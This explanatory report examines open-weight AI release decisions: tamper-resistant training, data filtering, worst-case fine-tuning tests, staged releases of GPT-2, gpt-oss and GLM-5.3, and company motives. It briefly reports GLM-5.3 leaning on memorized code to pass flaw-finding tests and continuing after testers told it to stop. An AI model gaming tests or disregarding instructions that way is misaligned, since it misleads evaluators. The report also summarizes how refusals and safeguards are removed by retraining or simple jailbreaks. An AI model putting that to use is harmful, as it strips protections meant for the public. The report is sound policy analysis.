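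With this approach, developers can only train a model against attacks they have thought of. The inventors of such methods often report that their safeguards withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test them, most fail far sooner, and the best last for only several hundred training steps. The few that last longer than most usually make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method, TAR, out of their comparison because it took a lot of computation and had done poorly in outside tests.

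They also tried teaching a model false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. Another AI model rewrote the hazardous papers to include errors, and the team added these versions to the training data. This often raised scores on the hazard quiz, possibly because the model still learned from the false papers how such questions and answers usually sound.

These failures may happen because developers start too late, once the model already has the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi intervened during pretraining instead. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them in a separate step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the medical text less probable. The table shows how much medical text their largest models needed to match an unfiltered one.

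| Protection | Tokens needed to undo it | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 100,000 | 1 |
| The same, then unlearning with RMU | 150,000 | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 | 2.2 times |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2,090,000 | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression grew with the size of the model, from 3 times at 113 million weights to 20 times at about a billion. Suppression had only a slight effect on general text. But two million tokens is 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data, far short of the ideal, in which removal would take nearly as much work as retraining. Glarou and Jaggi caution that they tested medicine rather than a hazardous subject, and that the trend may not continue in larger models.

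Tamper-resistant training does not appear in the documentation of any of the ten popular models that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined.

### The difficulty for fully open projects

When a project publishes its data and code, its filtering is much easier to check. Outsiders could search the training text for hazardous documents that the filter missed, including those in languages the developer's staff can't read. They could also see whether the developer had removed harmless material about a disease or a political subject.

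The same openness may help someone restore what the developer left out. Tse and colleagues note that nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights without the data and code. A fully open project supplies both. An attacker could also use the project's filter to find hazardous text, avoiding much of the labour that O'Brien and colleagues hope will be an obstacle. O'Brien's team published their code and models but, out of caution, withheld the documents they had removed.

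Holding back the removed documents may not achieve much if the project started from a public collection, because anyone could compare that collection with the published training data and see what was missing. The result might not be very useful if the filter was crude, since most of the missing documents could be harmless. O'Brien and colleagues' word list alone removed about 35 million documents from the main collection, most of them probably harmless. A more accurate filter would discard less harmless text, but the documents it removed would be a better guide for an attacker. No study has measured how much this would help an attacker, and it may help very little with knowledge already in any university library.

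A public project could compromise by publishing the text it kept, the filter's error rates, and the number of documents it removed from each source and language. It could keep the filter and the removed documents private but let a few vetted outsiders inspect them. The public would then have to trust those inspectors, as it does with other dangerous research. Cryptography might eventually reduce the need for trust by letting a developer prove that it had excluded certain data without revealing the data. For now, such a proof for a large training run would take far too much computing power.

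With this compromise, the project might lose its "open source" label. The Open Source AI Definition requires developers to share their complete data-preparation code, which would probably include the filter, though not documents that the developer never trained on. The G7's exception for data that developers cannot legally or technically share does not clearly cover dangerous material. The maintainers of these definitions may have to decide whether to allow a reasonable exception for safety filters.

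### What a public project could do now

A project like Apertus could adopt two-stage filtering for biology using existing methods. The larger Apertus model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 27 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues screened. If computing time grew in proportion to the text, filtering would take about 79,000 chip-hours, or 1.3 percent of the computing used to train the model, and cost about $120,000.

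Other costs are harder to estimate. Experts would have to label examples and write tests, and the $200,000 spent on WMDP is a rough guide to the cost of that work. The project should also try the filter on small models first, because its faults may not show until the end of a long training run, and the developer might then have to start again. Training two models of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*, one with the filter and one without, would cost about $47,000. Altogether, the costs excluding salaries come to about $370,000, or 4 percent of the roughly $9 million that Apertus's computing would have cost at the same price per chip-hour.

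Filtering text in many languages could take much more work. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a mostly English collection, while Apertus's text covers more than 1,800 languages. A list of English terms would miss a virology paper in Korean. A sensible project would start with the languages in which most biological research appears and accept that some material in other languages will get through. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, so a few missed papers could affect them more than they did a model with 6.9 billion weights.

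Filtering has a further advantage for a project that publishes its base model and intermediate versions, because it affects all of them, while refusals exist only in the finished assistant.

Circuit breaking would take few resources to add and gives some protection against casual misuse. Suppression during pretraining is better suited to research for now. The Swiss team behind Apertus would be well placed to try it on a larger scale, because one of the team's universities is EPFL, where Glarou and Jaggi work. Casper and colleagues observe that private developers have little incentive to pay for such work, since even a good safeguard for an open model will resist only limited tampering. Public funders have better reason to pay, because any open developer could use the results.

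A filter does little to protect the public while an unfiltered model of equal ability is free to download. It matters most for a public model that is more capable than other open models. Such a model would probably also be good at programming, and no filter yet offers much protection against its hacking skill, so the developer would have to address that danger when deciding whether to publish the weights.

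## How a developer decides whether to release weights

A developer considering whether to publish a capable model has to choose what to test, which results would stop the release, who judges those results, and whether to offer more limited access instead of a public download. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for these decisions in 2025, so developers have mostly made their own rules.

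### Testing the worst version of a model

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes three main ways to test a model for dangerous abilities. Automated tests include quizzes and hacking exercises. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help out of the model. Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. A company that hosts its model can run all three with refusals and filters in place, because that is the only version its users will have.

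The same tests on an open-weight model would measure safeguards that users can remove. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that includes CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers, before release, to retrain a copy of the model to be as useful as possible for hacking or biology, and then measure what it can do. If a model completes 2 of 100 attack-building tasks before retraining, because it refuses most of the others, and 30 afterwards, the developer should decide as if it were releasing the retrained copy.

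Even this kind of test measures only what one team could achieve with the methods it had. A year later, someone with better training methods or tools may get more out of the same weights. The computer scientist David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

The results also depend on which attacker the testers have in mind. A trial in which biology students use the model for an afternoon is weak evidence of what a funded group could do with it in a year. Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker before testing begins, including their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Otherwise a developer could look at the results and then decide that only the weaker attackers matter. Medical researchers commit to a plan of analysis before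 a trial for a similar reason.

### Why the threshold should be lower

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can misuse it and nobody can monitor them or cut them off.

Suppose 1,000 people try to use a model for serious attacks, and one in 50 of those who get its help succeeds. If a company hosts the model and its safeguards stop 90 percent of these people, 100 get help and two succeed. If the company publishes the weights, all 1,000 get help and 20 succeed. To keep successful attacks at two, the company could publish only a model that enables one in 500 people to succeed.

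The difference is smaller if the hosted safeguards are weak. If they stop only half of the 1,000 people, the hosted model leads to ten successful attacks, and publishing the weights only doubles that number. In tests, sophisticated attackers get past hosted safeguards about half the time, so a closed developer that wants a much higher threshold should have to show that its safeguards work. Tse and colleagues also think developers may be able to raise the threshold for open models over time if outsiders find threats and help fix them.

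Worst-case testing already accounts for people removing refusals, so a developer shouldn't lower the threshold for that reason too. The threshold is lower because there are more attackers and no way to stop them after release.

### Options between closed and open

Developers can often give people much of what they want from open weights without a public download.

| Option | What users get | What the developer can still do |
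|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The model's answers | Filter requests, ban users, withdraw the model |
| Sandbox | A controlled environment for experiments | Keep the weights and watch how people use the model |
| Gated download | A copy of the weights, for approved users only | Choose who gets a copy and set security rules |
| Staged release | Smaller versions or limited access first, weights later | Stop before the last stage |
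| Public download | A permanent copy | Publish warnings and improved versions |

*Beyond the Binary* bases its version of gated downloads on medical archives such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to approved researchers who meet security standards. But a gated download can leak. If 50 institutions each have a 1 percent chance of losing their copy in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is:

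1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

One leak could make the weights permanently public. Researchers can use a sandbox without receiving copies, but they then depend on whoever runs it, and somebody has to pay for the computers.

### GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage plausibly for several paragraphs. In February it announced the model but published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. Its staff feared people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. OpenAI published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

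In the meantime, readers in a Cornell survey rated text from the largest version of GPT-2 only slightly more credible than text from the next largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the largest version's text, but did not think this was accurate enough to rely on alone. By November, the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

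The delay could not have kept the full model out of circulation much longer. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own full-size version and estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Some researchers also accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of preventing others from checking its claims.

Little of the harm that OpenAI feared in 2019 appeared during those nine months, but the gradual release gave outsiders time to study the model. The release was informative because each version was only somewhat more capable than the last. Developers can learn less from a gradual release about an ability that appears suddenly in the largest version.

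### gpt-oss

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss, in August 2025. It had planned the release for July, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas.

OpenAI's researchers ran a worst-case test on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They trained one copy, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology tasks relevant to weapons, and another to solve hacking challenges. They compared these copies with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level of ability at which its safety rules require stronger safeguards. The retrained copies generally did worse than o3, and OpenAI's internal safety committee concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" either.

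The biology results were less reassuring than this conclusion suggests. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. DeepSeek and Kimi models, whose weights were already public, did about as well. The best models were within five points of the testers' estimate for human experts. The release therefore added little to what people could already download, but those models were already close to expert level on this test. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology.

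Three groups of outside experts reviewed OpenAI's testing methods, and the company adopted many of their recommendations, but the experts had no power to stop the release. *Beyond the Binary*, written a few days before the release, welcomes the delay as a possible precedent but objects that the tests were voluntary, followed the company's own rules and had no outside oversight. The expert reviews only partly answer these objections.

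OpenAI also applied the same "High" threshold to gpt-oss that it uses for hosted models. By Tse and colleagues' reasoning, this was too lenient, because worst-case testing does not account for the larger number of attackers who can use a public model. OpenAI could reply that gpt-oss added little risk because comparable open models already existed. That is a good argument about gpt-oss, but it does not justify using the same threshold for every future model.

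### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A Reuters article in The Standard reproduces the company's published comparison of GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified these results at the time.

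| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-building tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

While it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.ai let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings. The company said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. It planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It also argued that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and offered to audit selected open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously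 given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai's restrictions on the weights were temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model for almost any purpose.

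CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American systems.

Anthropic followed on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from the spring, did so in 56, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Z.ai's comparison showed a wider gap, but it used the newer Mythos 5 and a score that gives credit for partial success. In one of Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and GLM-5.2 on none.

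Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who carried out the assessment for Anthropic, also found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, though they acknowledge that it also helps defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and earns money from closed models, so it gains if customers or governments distrust open ones. Its findings about the model's ability deserve some confidence because CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 highly, but the comparison of safeguards needs more independent checking.

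The security company Irregular tested the published version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attacks in a similar but not identical test.

Irregular also found that memorized code can distort test results. When it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs, code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Such a test can overstate a model's ability to find unknown flaws. In a separate test, the model kept reproducing memorized code after the testers had told it not to. A developer that looks only at the number of correct answers would miss both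 problems.

Z.ai's two-week delay was better than none, but too short to fix much. Even Firefox's fixes take a median of 19 days to reach a release. The CAISI and Anthropic assessments came 20 and 32 days after the weights were public, too late to affect the decision. The plan to reserve sensitive functions for verified users also makes little sense once people have the weights, unless Z.ai removed those abilities from the public version. Irregular's results suggest that many remained.

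### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework in November 2026. It asks developers to judge an open-weight release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** covers where and how people will run the model, and who will oversee it. The developer has little control over this once the weights are public.
- **Threat source** covers who or what might cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources like a developer's own.
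- **Enabling capability** covers what a well-resourced group could get the model to do after retraining it.
- **Societal resilience** covers how well people can prevent harm or recover from it, for example by repairing software or by checking orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that danger society can absorb. The same model might therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next. The developer then places the release in one of three zones.

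| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and channels for reporting problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Use a staged or restricted release, or host the model while considering publication |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for a severe danger, such as biological weapons | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

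The framework gives no formula for combining the four dimensions, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. It explicitly allows for this because developers differ in how much risk they will accept.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release, but they do not place it in a zone or discuss how easily testers at CAISI or Anthropic might have bypassed its safeguards. They cite Z.ai's statement of 14 August as evidence that the company finished its safety evaluations before publishing the weights, but the two weeks of safety work were only beginning then. An independent account of the release would have been more convincing.

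*Beyond the Binary* also recommends matching the degree of openness to the risk, but puts more of the burden of proof on the developer. Its tiers of openness depend on demonstrated safety, and developers should open a model only when credible evidence shows they can control the risks. Tse and colleagues put more weight on whether the benefits of a release justify its marginal risk.

Suppose a new model is slightly better at hacking than existing open ones, and anyone can remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues might allow a staged release because the model adds little danger. Under a strict reading of *Beyond the Binary*, the developer would have to keep the weights private. If Krueger is right that tests cannot show that a system is safe, this reading could prevent developers from publishing the weights of almost any model with seriously dangerous abilities. *Beyond the Binary* accepts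 that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, even though most of the world would then have no access to them.

The two proposals also give outsiders different roles. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that government institutes such as AISI lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The framework recommends outside audits, especially for models ahead of the closed frontier, but leaves the release decision with the developer.

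### A public laboratory's decision

Suppose that in December 2026 a public laboratory wants to publish the weights of a model as capable as the best closed models of that June. Those included the restricted Mythos 5.

The laboratory starts with enabling capability. Its staff retrain copies of the model for biology and hacking and compare them with the strongest public models. If the laboratory filtered biology material out of its training data, and the retrained copy is no better at biology than existing open models, the decision depends on hacking. If the laboratory's model matches Mythos 5 and GLM-5.3 is still the best open competitor, Z.ai's figures suggest that the release would add little to anyone's ability to find flaws. However, the model could complete 247 attack-building tasks in six hours, about 1.9 times the 130 that GLM-5.3 completes.

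The laboratory then considers who could use this ability. The model is too large for most people to retrain, but a professional team could remove its refusals and share the altered copy. The laboratory should therefore expect ordinary criminals to have such a copy soon after release. The deployment environment would not help much, because nobody could monitor or cut off the people running that copy.

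Resilience depends partly on how long defenders have had comparable models. In the earlier example, the software company and its customers needed seven months to find flaws, write fixes and install them. If the company got access to Mythos 5 in June, its slowest customers would still be exposed for a month after a December release. Companies without access would be further behind.

This puts the model in the yellow zone. The laboratory could host it for the public, open a sandbox for researchers and let software maintainers use the model to find flaws in their software. It could also set a date in three months to run new tests and reconsider releasing the weights. Several discoveries could change the decision.

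| New fact | Likely effect on the decision |
|---|---|
| Someone else publishes an equally capable model | Moves toward green, since holding back the weights would protect few people |
| Most users of important software install the fixes | Moves toward green, if new tests find no other serious danger |
| Retraining lets the model give novices effective help with biological weapons | Moves to red |
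| A new training method makes the altered model much better at hacking | Stays yellow for longer, or moves to red |
| The weights leak | Shifts the effort to warning people and repairing software |

A drawback of the first row is that small risks can add up over many releases. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers review the cumulative effect periodically, but a single laboratory cannot control what others publish.

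Delaying release helps less with biological threats than with hacking, because people do not become safer from a new virus unless someone uses the time to improve DNA screening, vaccines or other defences. A developer should therefore not rely on a short delay to address a serious biological danger.

### Who should have the final say

A laboratory that didn't depend on revenue would find some of these choices easier, since it could run a sandbox for years at a loss. OpenAI was still a nonprofit with little commercial revenue when it first held back GPT-2 and released it in stages. But public funding does not by itself produce careful testing. Prelude, which was publicly funded, was released with no reported test for dangerous knowledge.

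A public laboratory may also have non-financial reasons to publish a model's weights. If its main purpose is openness, keeping a model private looks like a failure. Z.ai could sell access to GLM-5.3 while holding back the weights, but a hosted model would give the public laboratory's supporters little of what they asked for. The people who run the laboratory should therefore not be the only judges of whether publication is safe.

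Governments have not settled who besides the developer should judge whether to release weights. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have identified restricting the publication of weights as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that nobody has established a clear procedure for doing so. The choice of experts would also affect the decision. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on biological weapons. The American National Academies of Sciences found that specialised design tools could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND, a research institute, warned that general language models were quickly approaching expert performance. Both agreed that making a biological weapon still required considerable expertise, but RAND treated the danger as more urgent.

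Under one reasonable arrangement, an outside panel could stop a release, and the laboratory's board would choose among the options the panel considers safe. The panel should include specialists in biology and computer security, and some members would need access to classified information. It should set its thresholds before seeing the results, and publish its reasons except where the details would help an attacker.

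Such a panel could become too cautious, because people would blame it for an attack but rarely for delaying a model that might have brought benefits. A government could also use the panel to withhold a model for political or commercial advantage. The panel should therefore be able to stop a release only because of specified dangers, and each decision to do so should expire after a few months unless the panel renews it. The panel should also have to say what new evidence would lead it to allow the release, so that the laboratory knows what to work on.

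## Why companies open or close their models

Companies build most of the strong open models, and no outside panel of this kind can stop their releases. Each company also has to consider how publishing a model would affect its revenue.

### When giving a model away pays

A company that has trained a model can charge for access or publish the weights. Once the weights are public, other firms can host the same model, so nobody can charge much more than it costs to run. The company may still profit if the free model leads people to buy something else it sells, such as chips or cloud computing.

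The training money is gone either way, so the choice depends on a comparison:

gain from publishing = extra profit on other products − profit lost on access

The table applies this to three imaginary companies, with yearly profits in millions of dollars.

| Company | Access profit if closed | Access profit if open | Extra profit elsewhere if open | Gain from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells chips | 300 | 50 | 1,200 | +950 |
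| Sells only access | 300 | 50 | 0 | −250 |
| Latecomer with few customers | 20 | 10 | 30 | +20 |

The latecomer earns little from selling access to its models, so it has little revenue to lose by publishing them. A free model also attracts attention, which brings in some paid work adapting the model for customers. But if its models catch up with the leaders, it could earn as much from access as the company in the second row, and publishing would then cost it money. It may therefore lose its commercial reason to publish just as its models become good enough for many people to depend on.

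### Meta, Nvidia and Mistral

Meta earns its money from advertising. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter from July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed model.

Meta later began citing safety as a reason to withhold its most capable models. In April 2026 it replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark and kept the weights private. By July it was offering version 1.1 to outside developers, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, and Hindustan Times reported that Zuckerberg was urging the United States to lower barriers for open models.

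If Meta starts to earn a lot from developers who use Muse Spark, Zuckerberg's 2024 argument will no longer apply to the company. Meta's safety concerns may also be sincere. Either motive would lead it to keep its best model private, so outsiders cannot tell from its conduct which matters more.

Nvidia gains from open models because everyone who runs one needs chips. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* explains that open models spread demand for Nvidia's products beyond a handful of leading developers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in July 2026 that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier, and Nvidia sells chips for both. Nvidia should have a reason to publish open models for as long as they increase its chip sales, which makes it a steadier supplier of them than a company that entered the market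 late. But it would gain less if people ran those models on a competitor's chips.

The French company Mistral resembles the latecomer in the table. It started in 2023 as an open-source developer, but in early 2024 it decided not to publish a new model, Mistral Large. According to a 2024 essay from Chatham House, a British think tank, critics questioned whether companies really made such changes for safety or for market value.

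### The Chinese developers

Chinese companies have several reasons to publish their models. Alibaba's large cloud business can gain customers from people who use its Qwen models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed only holds competitors off temporarily, and that publishing helps attract talented people. Moonshot and Z.ai sell access to models they also publish. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for 11 days before its deadline for releasing the weights, which gave it some time to sell access without competition from other hosts.

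Chinese open-weight models have won many American customers. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report by two US House committees, which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Airbnb told the committees that it had "limited flexibility" to adapt closed models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

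In August 2026, American customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, sent 60 percent of their tokens to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that this figure could greatly understate the use of Chinese models because it excludes companies that run the weights themselves. It also excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is a poor guide to the whole market.

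The House report describes Chinese openness as a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the openness as sharing and accuses the United States of politicising open source. Even without a state plan, the companies' commercial reasons would explain most of what they publish. Open weights also create less dependence than hosted access. If Moonshot stopped publishing, Anysphere could keep using Kimi K2.5, but it would have to find another source of improvements.

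### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic earn revenue by selling access to their own models, like the company in the table's second row. Openness was originally part of OpenAI's identity. By February 2023, long before its recent restructuring, OpenAI had written that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness" (quoted in the Chatham House essay). It wanted to "safely share access" instead.

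OpenAI has since published gpt-oss, which was generally weaker than its closed models. A company that sells access can release a weaker model openly and still charge customers who need the strongest one. The open model also keeps some customers with lesser needs from going to a competitor.

Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, and gives this as a reason for caution when models have dangerous abilities. He is right about the loss of control, and his argument also favours the way Anthropic makes money.

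### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Most open developers, including public ones, distribute their models through Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face*.

Public projects rely on such a site because distributing a model can be expensive. The smaller Apertus model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If all four million Apertus downloads had been complete copies of that version, they would have totaled 64 million gigabytes. At an assumed 5 cents a gigabyte, sending them out would have cost roughly $3.2 million, about a third of the price of the computing used to train the larger model.

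Nvidia has a good reason to keep its promise, since it sells more chips when people can easily find and run models. But its interests differ from the public's in narrower ways. It could give more prominence to models that run best on its own chips, learn which models are gaining users before its competitors do, or raise the price of storage for projects that bring it little business.

The promise also depends on who runs Nvidia and on the company's relations with the government. Huang resigned in November 2026 over reports about his private life, and the board announced on 23 November it would reinstate him. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that President Trump and Vice-President J.D. Vance had intervened personally, partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models. A president with that much influence over Nvidia might also ask it to remove Chinese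 models from the site.

People who have already downloaded a model would keep it, and its licence usually lets them share it elsewhere. But they would lose the catalogue and discussions, and programs that fetch models from the site automatically would stop working. Public developers could protect themselves by keeping complete copies at several universities or supercomputing centres and publishing a digital fingerprint of each file, so that users can check a copy from any source. Storing the files would be cheap compared with serving millions of downloads, so these copies would work better as a backup than as a replacement for the site.

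### The letter of July 2026

The argument over motives became public in July 2026. On 20 July, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly tried to restrict Chinese open models. According to PPC Land's summary of the report, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered an order letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials worried about innovation had stopped these attempts, but Kimi's success gave supporters of restrictions a new argument.

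Four days later, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories on 2 August and credited Microsoft with organising the letter. Microsoft's copy of the letter (Microsoft, 2026) lists more than 270 as of 3 August. The list now includes Amazon and the nonprofit EleutherAI, but not Anthropic.

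The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, schools and small companies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task. They also expect more competition in chips, cloud services and applications, and more control for customers over their own data. They concede that nobody can take back a released model and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find faults that a closed developer might miss.

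They ask the government to provide computing power for researchers and start-ups, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want the law to target only unlawful copying from closed models.

Anthropic published its reply on 27 July, under Amodei's name. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression, which it could do without publishing anything.

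Amodei asked for three measures instead:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop smuggling.
- **Action on distillation.** Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation of closed models. Amodei says this can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.
- **Mandatory testing.** Developers should have to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for dangers in hacking, biology and loss of control before release.

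He agreed with the signatories on access and customer control, and on competition for at least some uses. He rejected their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that, in biology, a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

### What the motives can explain

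David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said that leading laboratories or their allies asked the administration every three to five months to ban open-source models. The source was anonymous and PPC Land's summary of the Axios report names no company, so the claim is weak evidence against any particular company.

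Anthropic's public position only partly fits the accusation. A company that wanted protection above all else would presumably have supported the ban, which Amodei acknowledged would shield American AI companies from competition. Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they too depend on closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out. But signing a letter requires little of a company, and the measures Anthropic prefers would also help its business.

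| Measure | Anthropic's public reason | How Anthropic might benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Keeps the strongest AI from authoritarian governments | Slows Chinese competitors |
| Action on distillation | Limits a way around the chip controls | Makes Claude harder to copy cheaply |
| Mandatory testing | Finds dangers before release | May stop competitors from publishing strong open models |

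Testing would burden Anthropic as well, since its own models would have to pass.

The letter's signatories have just as much at stake. Nvidia sells chips for open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run them, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups. DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its work. EleutherAI has no chips or cloud services to sell, but restrictions would hurt it because it develops open models. The Chinese government can gain too. Fortune (2026) noted that President Xi Jinping was making a similar case for openness at the time, when Chinese companies led in open models.

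An argument can be sound even if whoever makes it profits from it. CAISI's tests, for example, supported Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3. Similarly, Nvidia wants to sell chips, but Hugging Face's experience with an open model during the July attack is just as useful as evidence.

Nvidia and its allies admit that released weights cannot be recalled, and Anthropic admits that open models increase access and competition. Because each admission hurts the speaker's own case, readers can rely on both points without trusting either side.

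It is still unclear whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, and companies' motives cannot settle the question. The answer probably differs by field. In cybersecurity, an organisation can use an open model to investigate a break-in within hours. In biosecurity, vaccinating a country takes much longer, even with a model's help. Independent tests before release would provide better evidence than companies' assurances. A public developer could help by publishing its test results even when they count against releasing its own model.

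### European rules

The EU's AI Act sets duties for anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) in the EU, including public bodies and developers in other countries. According to PPC Land, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at 10²³ training operations.

Articles 53 and 54 of the EU AI Act partly exempt open-source developers from its rules. To qualify, developers must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. They do not have to prepare the technical documents that other developers owe to regulators and to companies building on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary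 of their training data.

The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can dispute that classification, and the Commission can also apply it to models below that threshold with similar capabilities.

| Training operations | Duties for an open-source developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²³ | Usually none under these rules | The models in *Deep Ignorance* |
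| 10²³ to 10²⁵ | Copyright policy and summary of training data | Prelude 9B, Apertus 70B |
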